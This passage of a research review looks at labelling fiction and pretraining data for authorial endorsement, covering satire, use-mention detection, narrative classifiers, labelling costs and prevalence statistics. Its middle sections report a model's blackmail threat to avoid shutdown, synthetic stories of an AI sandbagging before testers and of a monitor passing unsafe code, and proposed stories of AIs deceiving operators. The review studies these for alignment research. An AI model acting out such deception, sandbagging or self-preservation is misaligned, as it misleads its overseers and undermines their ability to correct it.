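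Verbal tics are similarly poor evidence about a narrator's norms. Swift's narrator writes "I think it is agreed by all parties", which includes "I think" from the list of hedges, but a sincere pamphleteer could easily have used the same phrase. How well a narrator remembers dates and events also doesn't show whether their morals are sound.

The annotators may have agreed so well because checking whether a narrator hedges is easier than working out the norms of a novel. Their kappa of 0.75 on hedging doesn't mean that experts would agree on a novel's norms.

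Snippets are also too short to answer the second question. The fiction samples average 194 tokens, and the longest has 924. In *Huckleberry Finn*, some of the best evidence against Huck's view of slavery is in chapter 23, where he hears Jim grieving for his wife and children, eight chapters before he tears up the letter. In other novels the decisive evidence comes at the end, as with Severus Snape. Brei and colleagues recommend trying the task on full stories and books. Current models can read a whole novel at once, though this costs more, so researchers could label the same passage with and without the rest of the book and measure how often the label changes. No published study seems to have done this for endorsement.

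### Asking for the gap directly

Satirical news fits Booth's definition better. A reporter with a straight face accepts whatever the article is mocking, and the article is short enough for a model to read in full. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, collected 500 articles from The Onion, an American site, and 500 from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian one. They asked models to identify the real event, person or habit behind each article, then answer four questions:

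- Which of TUNA's four stock characters is the narrator?
- What does the narrator present on the surface?
- What does the implied author actually believe?
- How does the gap between the two create the satire?

The models could search the web first, because many of the jokes depend on local news. One Betoota article is about companies that cover themselves in rainbows every year but won't bail out Mardi Gras. A good answer described the surface story as a simple failure of sponsorship and the implied author's view as criticism of companies that use gay pride for profit without supporting the community.

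Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the article justified the choice of stock character, and scored the other parts of the answers from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the Betoota articles:

| Model | Real-world target | Surface account | Implied author's belief | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.93 | 3.37 | 2.54 | 2.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.97 | 3.94 | 3.55 | 2.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.14 | 3.80 | 3.16 | 2.75 |
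| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.97 | 3.88 | 3.87 | 3.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.14 | 4.96 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.00 |

The small models could usually describe an article's surface meaning, but they did worse on the belief behind it and worst on the gap between the two. The two GPT-5.6 models, released by OpenAI in 2026, scored almost perfectly on all three, but Gupta and colleagues tested them on only 100 articles, all from Betoota.

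People checked only 50 answers, all from Llama. Three of the study's authors scored them, and their agreement was 0.49 for the implied author's belief and −0.11 for the surface account, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their average scores for the implied author's belief had a correlation of 0.62 with Gemini's, so Gemini's scores are some evidence that one answer is better than another, but weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 is nearly always right.

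The stock characters added little, because the label depended more on the model than on the article. Llama called 354 of the 500 Betoota narrators naïfs, while Mistral called 295 of them madmen. Gupta and colleagues also tested a prompt without the literary terms, which asked for the main satirical technique, the text's surface meaning, the writer's belief and the gap between the two. The small models' explanations scored higher with this prompt than with the original in seven of eight comparisons. An auditor could therefore ask what a text presents and what its writer believes, without mentioning unreliable narrators.

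The models' factual mistakes matter more for endorsement. One satirical article describes Canada as a tiny winter sports nation that has surprised everyone with its first gold medal. A small model named the real skier and gave a decent account of the satire, but accepted that Canada was an underdog. A reader who believed that might well take the whole article as sincere praise. The evidence about what a satire endorses is often outside the text, so a model that reads every word can still miss it.

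For an audit, the study's greatest limitation is that its prompts told the models they were reading satire, so the models only had to describe the irony, not detect it. The study also included no sincere articles, so it couldn't measure how often the models would mislabel such texts as ironic. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts are ironic, and that a model labels all of them correctly but also labels 5 per cent of the others ironic. It will label 595 texts ironic, and 495 of those labels will be wrong.

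### Mentioning something harmful

Many novels depict cruelty without irony. When the narrator reports a beating or a character makes a hateful speech, the annotator has to decide whether the work endorses it. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem on social media as the use-mention distinction, a term from philosophy. Someone who calls a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy" is using the phrase, while someone who replies that this description is inaccurate is only mentioning it.

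Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested GPT-4 on pairs of harmful posts and replies that argued against them. The model mistook mention for use in 20 per cent of replies to hate speech and 23 per cent of replies to misinformation. When asked to detect hate speech or misinformation instead, it made fewer mistakes but still flagged about one reply in ten.

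They then gave GPT-4 a definition of the distinction, some worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step.

| GPT-4 | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Replies wrongly flagged, original prompt | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| Replies wrongly flagged, new prompt | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Harmful posts caught, original prompt | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| Harmful posts caught, new prompt | 77.6% | 89.6% |

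The new prompt removed more than half of the false alarms and only slightly increased the number of harmful posts missed. With the old prompt, replies that attacked misinformation with words such as "lies" and "fake" had caused fewer errors than politer ones. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25 per cent of those with quotation marks and 10 per cent of those without, although few replies contained them.

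A newer test suggests that this simple form of the problem may no longer be difficult. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote 163 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The sentences in each pair differ as little as possible, but only one is misogynistic, and a model must label both correctly to get credit. On the 72 pairs that contain a slur, the best of five simple classifiers failed about one in five. A leading language model labelled all 416 sentences in the test correctly, but it had been exposed to the test's design, and Yadav and Bhardwaj call its score an optimistic ceiling.

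Their main example also shows that this test covers little of the problem in fiction. "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong" counts as harmless and "She was called [slur]" as misogynistic, but a novelist could write the second sentence out of sympathy for the woman. The language model marked two patterns as borderline because they reported a slur without condemning it.

### Cruelty that nobody condemns

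Text that reports harm without condemning it is also hard to label in pretraining data. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) separated web pages that promote something harmful ("toxic") from pages that only discuss it ("topical"). Two experts labelled 491 pages, agreeing with an alpha of 0.77. With a prompt tuned for the task, GPT-4o got an F1 of 0.83 for toxic pages overall but only 0.67 for hate and violence. Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower score to pages that report a hateful or violent incident without trying to justify it.

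They also trained a small classifier on GPT-4o's labels. It takes up to 1,024 tokens, and its F1 for toxic hate and violence was 0.51, measured against those labels rather than the experts'. Most of its false alarms were on the same kind of page. OpenAI's moderation tool has a similar weakness. OpenAI distinguishes extremely graphic violence from neutral depictions in context, but *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that the tool flagged a good deal of educational, historical and news text as violent.

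A novel that depicts cruelty is more like those reports than like a reply on social media. The person replying rejects the harmful claim, usually in the same sentence, while a novelist may show a master whipping a slave and move on, leaving the reader to judge from who suffers, who benefits and how the story ends. Even the polite replies that confused GPT-4 were far more explicit in their disapproval than such a scene.

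Even a model that never confused use with mention would fill in only part of the record, because the distinction helps to show who voices a value but not how the implied author judges it. In a sense, an author mentions everything a character says, including the speeches of heroes the author admires. Gligorić and colleagues told GPT-4 in their prompt that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful. That instruction works for replies, because the person replying disagrees with what they quote. Applied to fiction, it would lead a model to excuse a novel in which the hero makes the hateful speeches and is proved right.

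A model might instead answer from a famous novel's reputation. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models about 400 books. Half had been challenged, meaning that someone had formally tried to have them removed from or restricted in an American school or library. The study estimated that about 65 per cent of the challenged books and 5 per cent of the others contain sexual content, but the models mentioned it for 78 to 97 per cent of the challenged books and 38 to 51 per cent of the others. The models may have exaggerated less than this suggests, because the study counted mentions by matching keywords, which could include statements that a book has no sexual content. The prompts gave only the title and author, so the models had to rely on what they had learned about each book. If they do the same when they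 have the text, a label for a cruel scene may reflect what people say about the book.

Yadav and Bhardwaj's scoring method could help test this. Researchers could place the same cruel scene in two unfamiliar stories, one written to approve of the cruelty and one to condemn it, and give credit only if a model labels both correctly. A model that labeled every author as condemning cruelty would fail every pair, as would one that based its labels only on the scene.

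## Labelling pretraining data: NarraDolma and a filter for stories about AI

Most of the studies described so far used texts that someone had already identified as stories or satire. A pretraining corpus mixes stories with product pages, news and forum arguments, without labels to tell them apart. In 2026, two teams labelled this kind of data directly, though neither examined what a text endorses. One scored passages for narrative qualities, such as how closely they follow a character's perspective, but not for values. Its work shows how much text can be labelled at low cost. The other used keywords to remove text about AI, then trained models with and without that text, and found some evidence that it changes how a model behaves.

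### How much of the training text is fiction

Nobody outside the companies can say how much fiction the leading models train on. Roland and So (2026) collect some of what is known in *Generative AI & Fictionality*. OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018 on BookCorpus, a set of about seven thousand novels, many of them romance and fantasy. Google then trained BERT, another early language model, on BookCorpus and Wikipedia. Roland and So also cite Alex Reisner's count in *The Atlantic*, which found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train LLaMA, a later model from Meta, were fiction.

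Those 57,000 or so works are a third of the books but a far smaller share of the text. If they average 120,000 tokens each, they total about 7 billion tokens, or a third of one per cent of a two-trillion-token corpus. That estimate excludes fan fiction and all other stories on ordinary web pages, for which there seems to be no published count.

Even a small share of fiction in the training data can matter. Roland and So compared a BERT model trained on Wikipedia alone with one trained on Wikipedia and the novels, and found that the novels significantly affected how the model generates characters. They studied how a model invents plausible people, but did not examine which values those people hold.

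### From 400 passages to 13 million

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, worked with Dolma, an open corpus of more than three trillion tokens. They rated short passages from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Five concern agency:

- how far the passage follows one character's perspective (their version of focalization);
- emotion;
- thought;
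- change in a character's condition;
- conflict.

The other four concern setting: concrete language, sensory detail, and how firmly the passage places the reader in a time and in a place. The researchers also labelled pairs of events by which came first and whether one caused or enabled the other.

Johnson and colleagues began by extracting about 51 million three-sentence passages from 15 million documents. The documents came from twelve of Dolma's sources, including web crawls, news, Wikipedia, Reddit and the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg. They left out code, formal mathematics and scientific papers. One existing classifier scored how likely each passage was to be narrative, and another gave each document a topic and a format, such as "creative writing" or "user review". The researchers then drew stratified samples, setting a quota for each source and balancing the web pages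 across topics.

One of the study's authors labelled a first sample of 400 passages, and two other people also labelled about 120 of them to check agreement. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Google's Gemma 4 31B then rated half of the 400 passages with the same prompt. None of the three models was best at everything, and Johnson and colleagues chose Gemma because it was cheap and good enough.

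Gemma labelled 25,000 passages for agency and setting. Johnson and colleagues then trained NarraBERT, a pair of smaller classifiers, to reproduce those labels, a method called distillation. Each classifier is built on RoBERTa, an encoder with about 125 million parameters, roughly a 250th of Gemma's size. They tested NarraBERT on the other half of the human-labelled passages, then ran it on about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents to create the NarraDolma dataset.

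The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the qualities in each group.

| Labels compared | Agency | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| People with one another | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the human labels | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B with the human labels | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B with the human labels | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| NarraBERT with the human labels | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Across both groups, the three models average 0.71 and NarraBERT 0.68, so moving from 400 human-labelled passages to 13 million machine-labelled ones lost very little agreement. NarraBERT was weaker on some features, scoring 0.78 on focalization but only 0.52 on sensory detail. The models also found it harder to judge how events relate, with a kappa of about 0.56, compared with 0.68 between people.

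There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. The human labels are mostly one person's, so a model that scores 0.74 might agree less well with another expert. The paper also describes the classifier's training inconsistently. The main text describes training on Gemma's labels, while an appendix describes training on the human-labelled passages, with a final model fitted to all of them. If the appendix describes the model behind the published scores, NarraBERT was trained on its test passages, and 0.68 is too high.

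Agreement on focalization is much higher than the 0.55 to 0.65 among Hicke and colleagues' annotators, probably because the question is easier. Johnson and colleagues asked only how much some character's perspective shapes the passage, while Hicke's team asked which kind of focalization a paragraph had. A score of 5, like the "internal" label in Hicke's scheme, doesn't record whose perspective it is.

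### Why a source label isn't enough

Developers often choose pretraining data by source, for instance by adding more Reddit or less news. NarraDolma suggests that this is an imprecise way to control the stories a model is trained on. As expected, Reddit and Project Gutenberg scored high on focalization and conflict, and Wikipedia scored low. But documents within a category varied almost as much as documents in the whole sample.

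Johnson and colleagues measured this spread as a standard deviation, scaled so that the whole sample has a spread of 1. It averaged 0.96 within a source, 0.92 within a topic and 0.89 within a format. A document's format therefore accounts for very roughly a fifth of the variance (1 − 0.89²), and its source for less than a tenth. Technical documentation was much more uniform than the whole sample, at 0.31, while creative writing was slightly more varied, at 1.01, and Reddit had a spread of 1.09.

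An audit of fiction would look first at creative writing. Texts in this category vary this much in something as basic as whether they follow anyone's thoughts, so it would be odd to assume that their authors all approve of the same things. An auditor who read a few hundred stories would need a good reason to think they were typical before applying the result to everything labelled "creative writing".

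NarraDolma's averages can't be taken as averages for Dolma, because Johnson and colleagues deliberately oversampled narrative. They drew three quarters of the sample from passages that the first classifier had scored as probably narrative, and the other quarter without that test. If 10 per cent of Dolma's passages would pass the test, then all of the first three quarters and a tenth of the rest would pass, which makes 77.5 per cent of the sample. That is nearly eight times the share in Dolma. A better estimate of Dolma's share would use only the quarter drawn without the test, and correct for the balancing by topic.

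Johnson and colleagues say that the relative patterns are still informative, which seems right for large contrasts, such as the one between Reddit and Wikipedia. Smaller contrasts are less reliable. The Wikipedia passages in the sample are probably more like stories than most of Wikipedia.

### What three sentences leave out

In chapter 31 of *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck finishes his letter to Miss Watson and feels clean of sin. A three-sentence passage from that moment would score high for focalization, emotion and change of state. Those scores would be right, but they would be the same if Huck went on to post the letter instead of tearing it up. The passage might show the value and who voices it, but it would end before Huck acts and contain almost nothing about how Twain judges him.

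Three sentences will sometimes be enough, as when a fable ends by stating its moral. More often they will be too little text, as Brei and colleagues' snippets were. NarraBERT can't read more than 200 tokens at a time, and scoring more passages from each document wouldn't solve this because Johnson and colleagues average the scores. Averaging the scores for "feels clean of sin" and "tears up the letter" doesn't show that the second overturns the first.

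For context, the human annotators got a short description of each document. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote it after reading excerpts from the start, middle and end, with instructions not to interpret anything. Avoiding interpretation suits a study of form, where it might sway the ratings. An annotator judging endorsement would need an interpretive description that covers how the story ends and how it treats its characters.

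NarraDolma could still help find the right documents. Johnson and colleagues released each passage with its source document's identifier, so a researcher could pick out documents that score high on focalization and conflict and have a larger model read them in full.

### A blocklist for text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems behaving badly makes a model more likely to behave badly. They call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. The researchers needed a corpus with very little text about AI for the test, so they wrote a blocklist.

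The list removed any document that contained at least one of 221 terms. These were the names of fictional AIs (such as HAL 9000 and Skynet), AI companies and AI safety organisations, along with general terms such as "LLM". It also removed any document that contained both one of 128 words for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and one of 336 further terms, most of them negative, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The two could be anywhere in the document.

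This second rule is the closest the list comes to measuring sentiment, but it doesn't check what the negative word describes. It would remove a story in which a loyal robot leads children out of a dangerous cave. It would also remove a report on a robot football match, because "goals" is on the list.

Tice and colleagues deliberately accepted such mistakes. They had labelled 529 documents, of which 230 showed AI misbehaving or some other non-human intelligence in conflict with people. They wanted a list that caught all 230 and removed less than 10 per cent of the training data. The final version flagged 9.30 per cent of the pretraining data and 7.88 per cent of the data for midtraining, a shorter, later stage that uses better-quality text. They say such a list is probably unsuitable for training a real product.

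They don't report how much of the flagged text was about AI misbehaving. One document they print is a local news story about a public meeting on military ethics. Another is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a networking course before a guest predicts war between humans and any equally intelligent species. The third warns developers against building six harmful kinds of AI. A label for endorsement would distinguish that warning from an article recommending the same six kinds, whereas the blocklist removes both.

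### What training without that text changed

Tice and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For the filtered model, they replaced the removed documents with repeats of others to keep the amount of text the same. For other models, they kept the original corpus and added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and takes either the aligned or the misaligned option. These documents included research papers, news reports, science fiction and film summaries.

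The test had 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations. It wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook, and no synthetic documents matched those. The figures are the share of misaligned answers, so random guessing would give 50 per cent.

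| Training data | Articles | Textbook | Articles, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Unfiltered, aligned AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, aligned AIs added throughout | 4% | 4% | 7% |

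Post-training is the later stage in which developers teach a model to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. For the last column, Tice and colleagues also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Filtering helped, but its advantage on the article questions shrank from 14 points to 6 after post-training. Adding good examples helped far more, and most of that benefit lasted. Filtering made little difference once those examples were added. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the filtered model with good examples did slightly worse than the unfiltered one (16 per cent against 13). Tice and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't worth the effort in their setting.

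Surprisingly, adding bad examples throughout training left the model with fewer misaligned answers after post-training than the model that never had them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. When they added the bad examples only at the end, the harm persisted. Whether this kind of document helps or hurts can therefore depend on when the model sees it, so a label on the document isn't enough to predict its effect.

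The drop from 45 to 31 per cent is also hard to interpret. Some of it may come from the unfiltered model being the most inclined to pick an answer by its position. The test presents each question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50 per cent. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each version, so they can't say how much the figure would vary by chance.

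The filtered model may simply have learned little about what to expect from AI. On a separate personality test, it scored worse than the unfiltered model on traits such as narcissism, and closer to random guessing. Tice and colleagues think it had not learned well how an AI system should behave.

### Stories that condemn and stories that approve

The experiment can't show what fiction contributed. The keyword list removed novels about robots along with news, software articles and safety research, and Tice and colleagues don't report how much of the 9.30 per cent was fiction. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL kills most of the crew, and the film treats the killings as horrifying. A keyword that removes this story would also remove a fan's essay arguing that HAL was right. If the model improved because such text was missing, the improvement could have come from removing either kind.

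The synthetic documents don't separate the two either. One sample is a mock research paper about an AI monitor that reports unsafe code as safe. The paper treats this as a failure and discusses how to prevent it. Another is a science fiction passage about Nysa, an AI that hides its abilities from its testers. The narration describes this as careful, patient and aimed at doing good later. This description could express the narrator's approval or Nysa's reasoning in free indirect discourse. Both documents count as examples of misalignment, and the results combine their effects.

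Tice and colleagues tried two sets made entirely of stories, adding them during midtraining to models trained on filtered data. One set had 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI. In the rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other set had 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character. Both sets had much less effect than the main synthetic documents.

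This is weak evidence that fiction teaches models little. The main documents described the same situations as many of the test questions, while the stories were mostly set in low-stakes situations and much of their text was plot and scenery. Tice and colleagues also suggest that models this small may not be able to generalise from a story about a kind companion on a raft to a decision about deceiving their developers. A fair comparison would present the same decisions in both the stories and the main documents.

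### Whether endorsement predicts what a model learns

Some evidence suggests that models learn the same thing from a story whether its author condemns an act or approves of it. If so, endorsement labels would be of little use to developers.

In 2025 tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair to avoid being shut down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about 'Evil AI' behind Claude's blackmail threats* reports that Anthropic said in May 2026 it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Text that portrays an AI as evil usually disapproves of it. If Anthropic is right, the model picked up the behaviour even though accurate labels would have marked much of this text as rejecting blackmail and self-preservation.

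A model trained to predict text might well do this, because it has to learn what AI characters tend to do whether or not anyone approves. *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that in unfamiliar situations Claude treats the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and falls back on what its pretraining data led it to expect of an AI assistant. If so, the field for who acts on a value would predict more than the field for what the implied author thinks. But this is Anthropic's own explanation, and the press reports don't describe a model trained without the stories.

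*Believe It or Not* (2025) offers more direct evidence about facts. It trained models on documents that began by stating plainly that they were synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The models could easily recognise the warning when asked about it, but training still made them more likely to believe the false claims. The warnings weakened this effect only for the most outlandish claims. Similarly, a model may be able to label a story as condemning deceit and still learn deceit from it. But models may not learn values the way they learn facts, and a warning at the top of a document is cruder than a plot in which things go badly for the villain.

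Other evidence suggests that the treatment does matter. Thubron (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, reports that Anthropic got better results from documents about Claude's constitution (its written principles) and stories of AIs behaving admirably. Training worked best when it combined examples of good behaviour with the principles behind them. Many of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents similarly describe an AI considering the bad option and explain why it chose the other. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) also rewrites harmful text to explain the harm instead of just deleting it. Applied to fiction, this rewriting would make implied disapproval explicit.

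At least one project already checks for endorsement when annotating pretraining data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) prompts an annotator model to look for themes such as violence and deception, in fiction and other text, and to judge whether the text endorses, normalises or gives instructions for harm, or merely depicts it. This is the closest thing to an endorsement label for a pretraining corpus, but the judgement is one step in a free-form analysis, and the prompt doesn't require a separate label that could be counted. It also doesn't require the annotator to identify whether the narrator or the implied author endorses the harm. The annotator sees the text only up to a pause point, so it may have to judge a story before reading how it ends.

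To test the question directly, researchers could write several thousand stories in which an AI deceives its operators, each in four versions that cover every combination of whether the AI is caught and whether the story approves of the deceit or condemns it. The outcome has to vary separately from the story's judgment because condemned AIs in fiction usually lose, and a model might learn only that deceit fails. The four versions would match in length and in how they describe the deceit. Readers who didn't know which version was intended would check each story, and the researchers would drop any story on which the readers disagreed.

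The researchers would then train a separate copy of the same partly trained model on each version, and another on stories containing no AI as a control. They would repeat the training several times to measure chance variation. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining from scratch is unnecessary, since adding half a billion synthetic tokens at the end of training raised the misaligned share from 45 to 74 per cent. The researchers would test the models both before and after post-training, using questions about situations that weren't in the stories.

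Suppose the control model gives misaligned answers 45 per cent of the time. If the approving stories raise that to 60 per cent and the condemning ones raise it to 58, endorsement barely matters, and an auditor could do nearly as well by counting how often AIs deceive people. If the condemning stories lower it to 35 per cent, that count would mix harmful stories with useful ones, and labelling endorsement would be worthwhile. The same design would work for human characters and values such as revenge, which none of these training experiments covered.

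A second experiment would have to use real text, because attitudes are unusually clear in stories written for a study. An annotator model could sort the fiction flagged by Tice and colleagues' blocklist into approving and condemning stories, and researchers could train on matched samples of each. If only the invented stories made a difference, it would probably be because the annotator mislabelled too many of the real ones or because real stories are too ambiguous for one label. No published study seems to have run either experiment.

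## Cost, error rates and estimates for a whole corpus

A developer could probably afford to label every story in a pretraining corpus. The totals would be harder to trust, because when an attitude is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false labels than true ones. Human labels can correct for this, but people read slowly, so their labels soon cost more than everything else.

### What reading a corpus costs

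On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI had listed GPT-6 Sol at the same prices in late September. At $2 per million, reading a corpus of 3 trillion tokens once costs $6 million, and reading a 130,000-token novel costs 26 cents. Both companies halve these prices for batch jobs, which suit an audit because the answers aren't needed immediately.

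Anthropic's and OpenAI's cheapest current models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, each cost 10 cents per million input tokens for short prompts, or $300,000 for the corpus.

A distilled classifier costs even less. NarraBERT, which scored passages for narrative qualities, uses models with about 125 million parameters. Running such a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the whole corpus of 3 × 10¹² tokens needs 2 × (1.25 × 10⁸) × (3 × 10¹²), or 7.5 × 10²⁰ operations. A graphics processor (GPU) that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 2,100 hours. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the run would cost about $6,000.

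An auditor can also save money by giving a larger model less text.

| What reads the text | What it reads | Cost of one reading |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The whole corpus, 3 trillion tokens | $6 million |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | The whole corpus, in short pieces | $300,000 |
| A classifier with 125 million parameters | The whole corpus, in short pieces | About $6,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7 billion tokens of fiction, the rough estimate for LLaMA's training books | $14,000 |
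| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | A random sample of 10,000 novels | $2,600 |

These prices assume that the model reads each token once and writes nothing. If Sonnet reads the corpus in windows of 2,000 tokens, each overlapping the next by half to avoid splitting scenes, it reads everything twice. If the auditor also tries three wordings of the prompt, that rises to six times, for $36 million. A 100-token answer for each window and wording adds $9 million, and the instructions sent with each window would add more.

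Repeated questions about a whole novel are much cheaper because Anthropic discounts text that the model has processed recently. Asking Sonnet ten separate questions about a 130,000-token novel would cost $2.60 in input at the ordinary price, but about 44 cents if the auditor stores the novel first and reuses it.

Long prompts can cost extra, though. Haiku costs five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, so processing our novel costs 6.5 cents in one piece and 1.3 cents in two. Judging what a novel endorses often depends on the ending, so keeping the novel in one piece is probably worth the extra money.

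These figures will date quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80 per cent, to 20 cents per million input tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). This lowered the cost of reading 3 trillion tokens from about $3 million to $600,000. Two months later, the cost with GPT-6 Luna was half that.

### What one team paid

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, labelled enough fiction for their actual cost to be a useful comparison with these estimates. They took 10,272 short stories by human authors and had five language models write their own versions from the same premises, for a total of 61,608 stories averaging 4,753 words. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then answered 304 questions about each story's narrative choices. A few are close to questions about authorial endorsement, such as whether the narrator comments on the story's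 themes and whether the protagonist is morally ambivalent.

The labelling cost about $1,600, or 2.6 cents a story. At 1.3 tokens per word, the stories total about 380 million tokens. Google listed Gemini 3 Flash at 50 cents per million input tokens in August 2026, so a single reading would have cost about $190. The team paid over eight times that because it sent each story ten times, once for each group of questions, such as those on plot or setting, and also paid for the answers. Ten readings at full price would cost $1,900, so the team probably had some discount. At the same rate per token, labelling 3 trillion tokens would cost about $13 million.

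The repeated readings produced more complete records. In a trial on 12 stories, the model answered 95.4 per cent of the questions when it received one group at a time. When it received them all at once, it answered 68.4 per cent and tended to skip the later groups. An auditor who asks for all five fields for every value in a novel at once should expect the same problem.

Two people checked the model's work by answering 240 questions about 12 stories, but the model supplied nearly 19 million answers. Their kappas with the model were 0.91 and 0.77, and their kappa with each other was 0.74. That is good agreement, but 240 answers can't cover all 304 questions, so at least 64 had no human check.

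### Why rare attitudes defeat an accurate classifier

Say that one passage in 1,000 endorses slavery. A classifier catches 80 per cent of those passages (its sensitivity, another name for recall) and correctly passes over 98 per cent of the rest (its specificity). On a million passages, it would give these results:

| | Endorses slavery | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 19,980 | 20,780 |
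| Not flagged | 200 | 979,020 | 979,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier labels about 98 per cent of passages correctly. But it flags 2.08 per cent of them, twenty times the share that should be flagged, and only 3.8 per cent of its flags are correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it would need a specificity of 99.92 per cent. None of the studies of fiction described so far comes near that figure, and most of them had too few human labels to detect a specificity that high.

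The false flags would probably include many novels that depict slavery in order to condemn it, since those share the most vocabulary with passages that endorse it. A developer who deleted everything flagged would remove 25 passages for every one that endorses slavery, and might remove the best arguments against it.

A larger model could reread the flagged passages. They make up about 62 billion tokens of a 3-trillion-token corpus, so Sonnet could read them for about $125,000. Rereading would remove many false flags but would not recover the 200 passages the classifier missed. It would help less if the larger model had labeled the classifier's training data, since the two would tend to make the same mistakes.

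### Correcting the total

An auditor who only needs the total can correct it without knowing which flags are wrong. Epidemiologists do this for screening tests with a formula named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the slavery classifier, this gives

(0.02078 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.00078 / 0.78 = 0.001

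which is the right answer, 0.1 per cent.

The formula works here because we know the specificity exactly. An auditor would have to estimate it, perhaps by counting how many passages the classifier flags out of 200 that people have labelled as not endorsing slavery. The expected number is four, but two or six would not be unusual. If the classifier flags two, the estimated specificity is 99 per cent and the corrected share is 1.4 per cent, nearly fourteen times too high. If it flags six, the estimated specificity is 97 per cent and the corrected share is minus 1.2 per cent.

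The standard error, the typical size of such chance errors, is about

√(0.98 × 0.02 / 200) / 0.78 = 0.0127

or 1.3 percentage points, in an estimate of something whose true value is 0.1. Getting it down to 0.05 points would take about 129,000 labelled negatives. Even then, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly zero to 0.2 per cent.

People could get the same standard error without the classifier by labelling about 4,000 random passages. About four of those would endorse slavery, so the estimate would be imprecise, but no more so than the corrected one. For this attitude, correcting a 98-per-cent-accurate classifier's total for the corpus therefore takes over thirty times as many human labels as estimating from a random sample alone.

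The correction works much better for common attitudes. If 30 per cent of passages had the attitude, the same 1.3 points of error would hardly matter.

### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a more general method, which doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The auditor has a model label *N* works and has people label a random sample of *n* others, which the model labels too. If *f* is the model's label for a work and *Y* is the human one, the estimated share is

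θ = (average of *f* over the *N* works) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* works)

The second average measures how far the model overstates the share, and subtracting it removes the bias.

Suppose that a model labels 100,000 stories and marks 33 per cent of them as approving of a hero who lies. Readers and the model then both label another 500 stories. The model marks 35 stories as approving that the readers do not, and the readers mark 20 that the model does not. The model therefore overstates the share by 15 in 500, or 3 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 30 per cent.

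The 95 per cent confidence interval is

θ ± 1.96 × √(variance of (*f* − *Y*) / *n* + variance of *f* / *N*)

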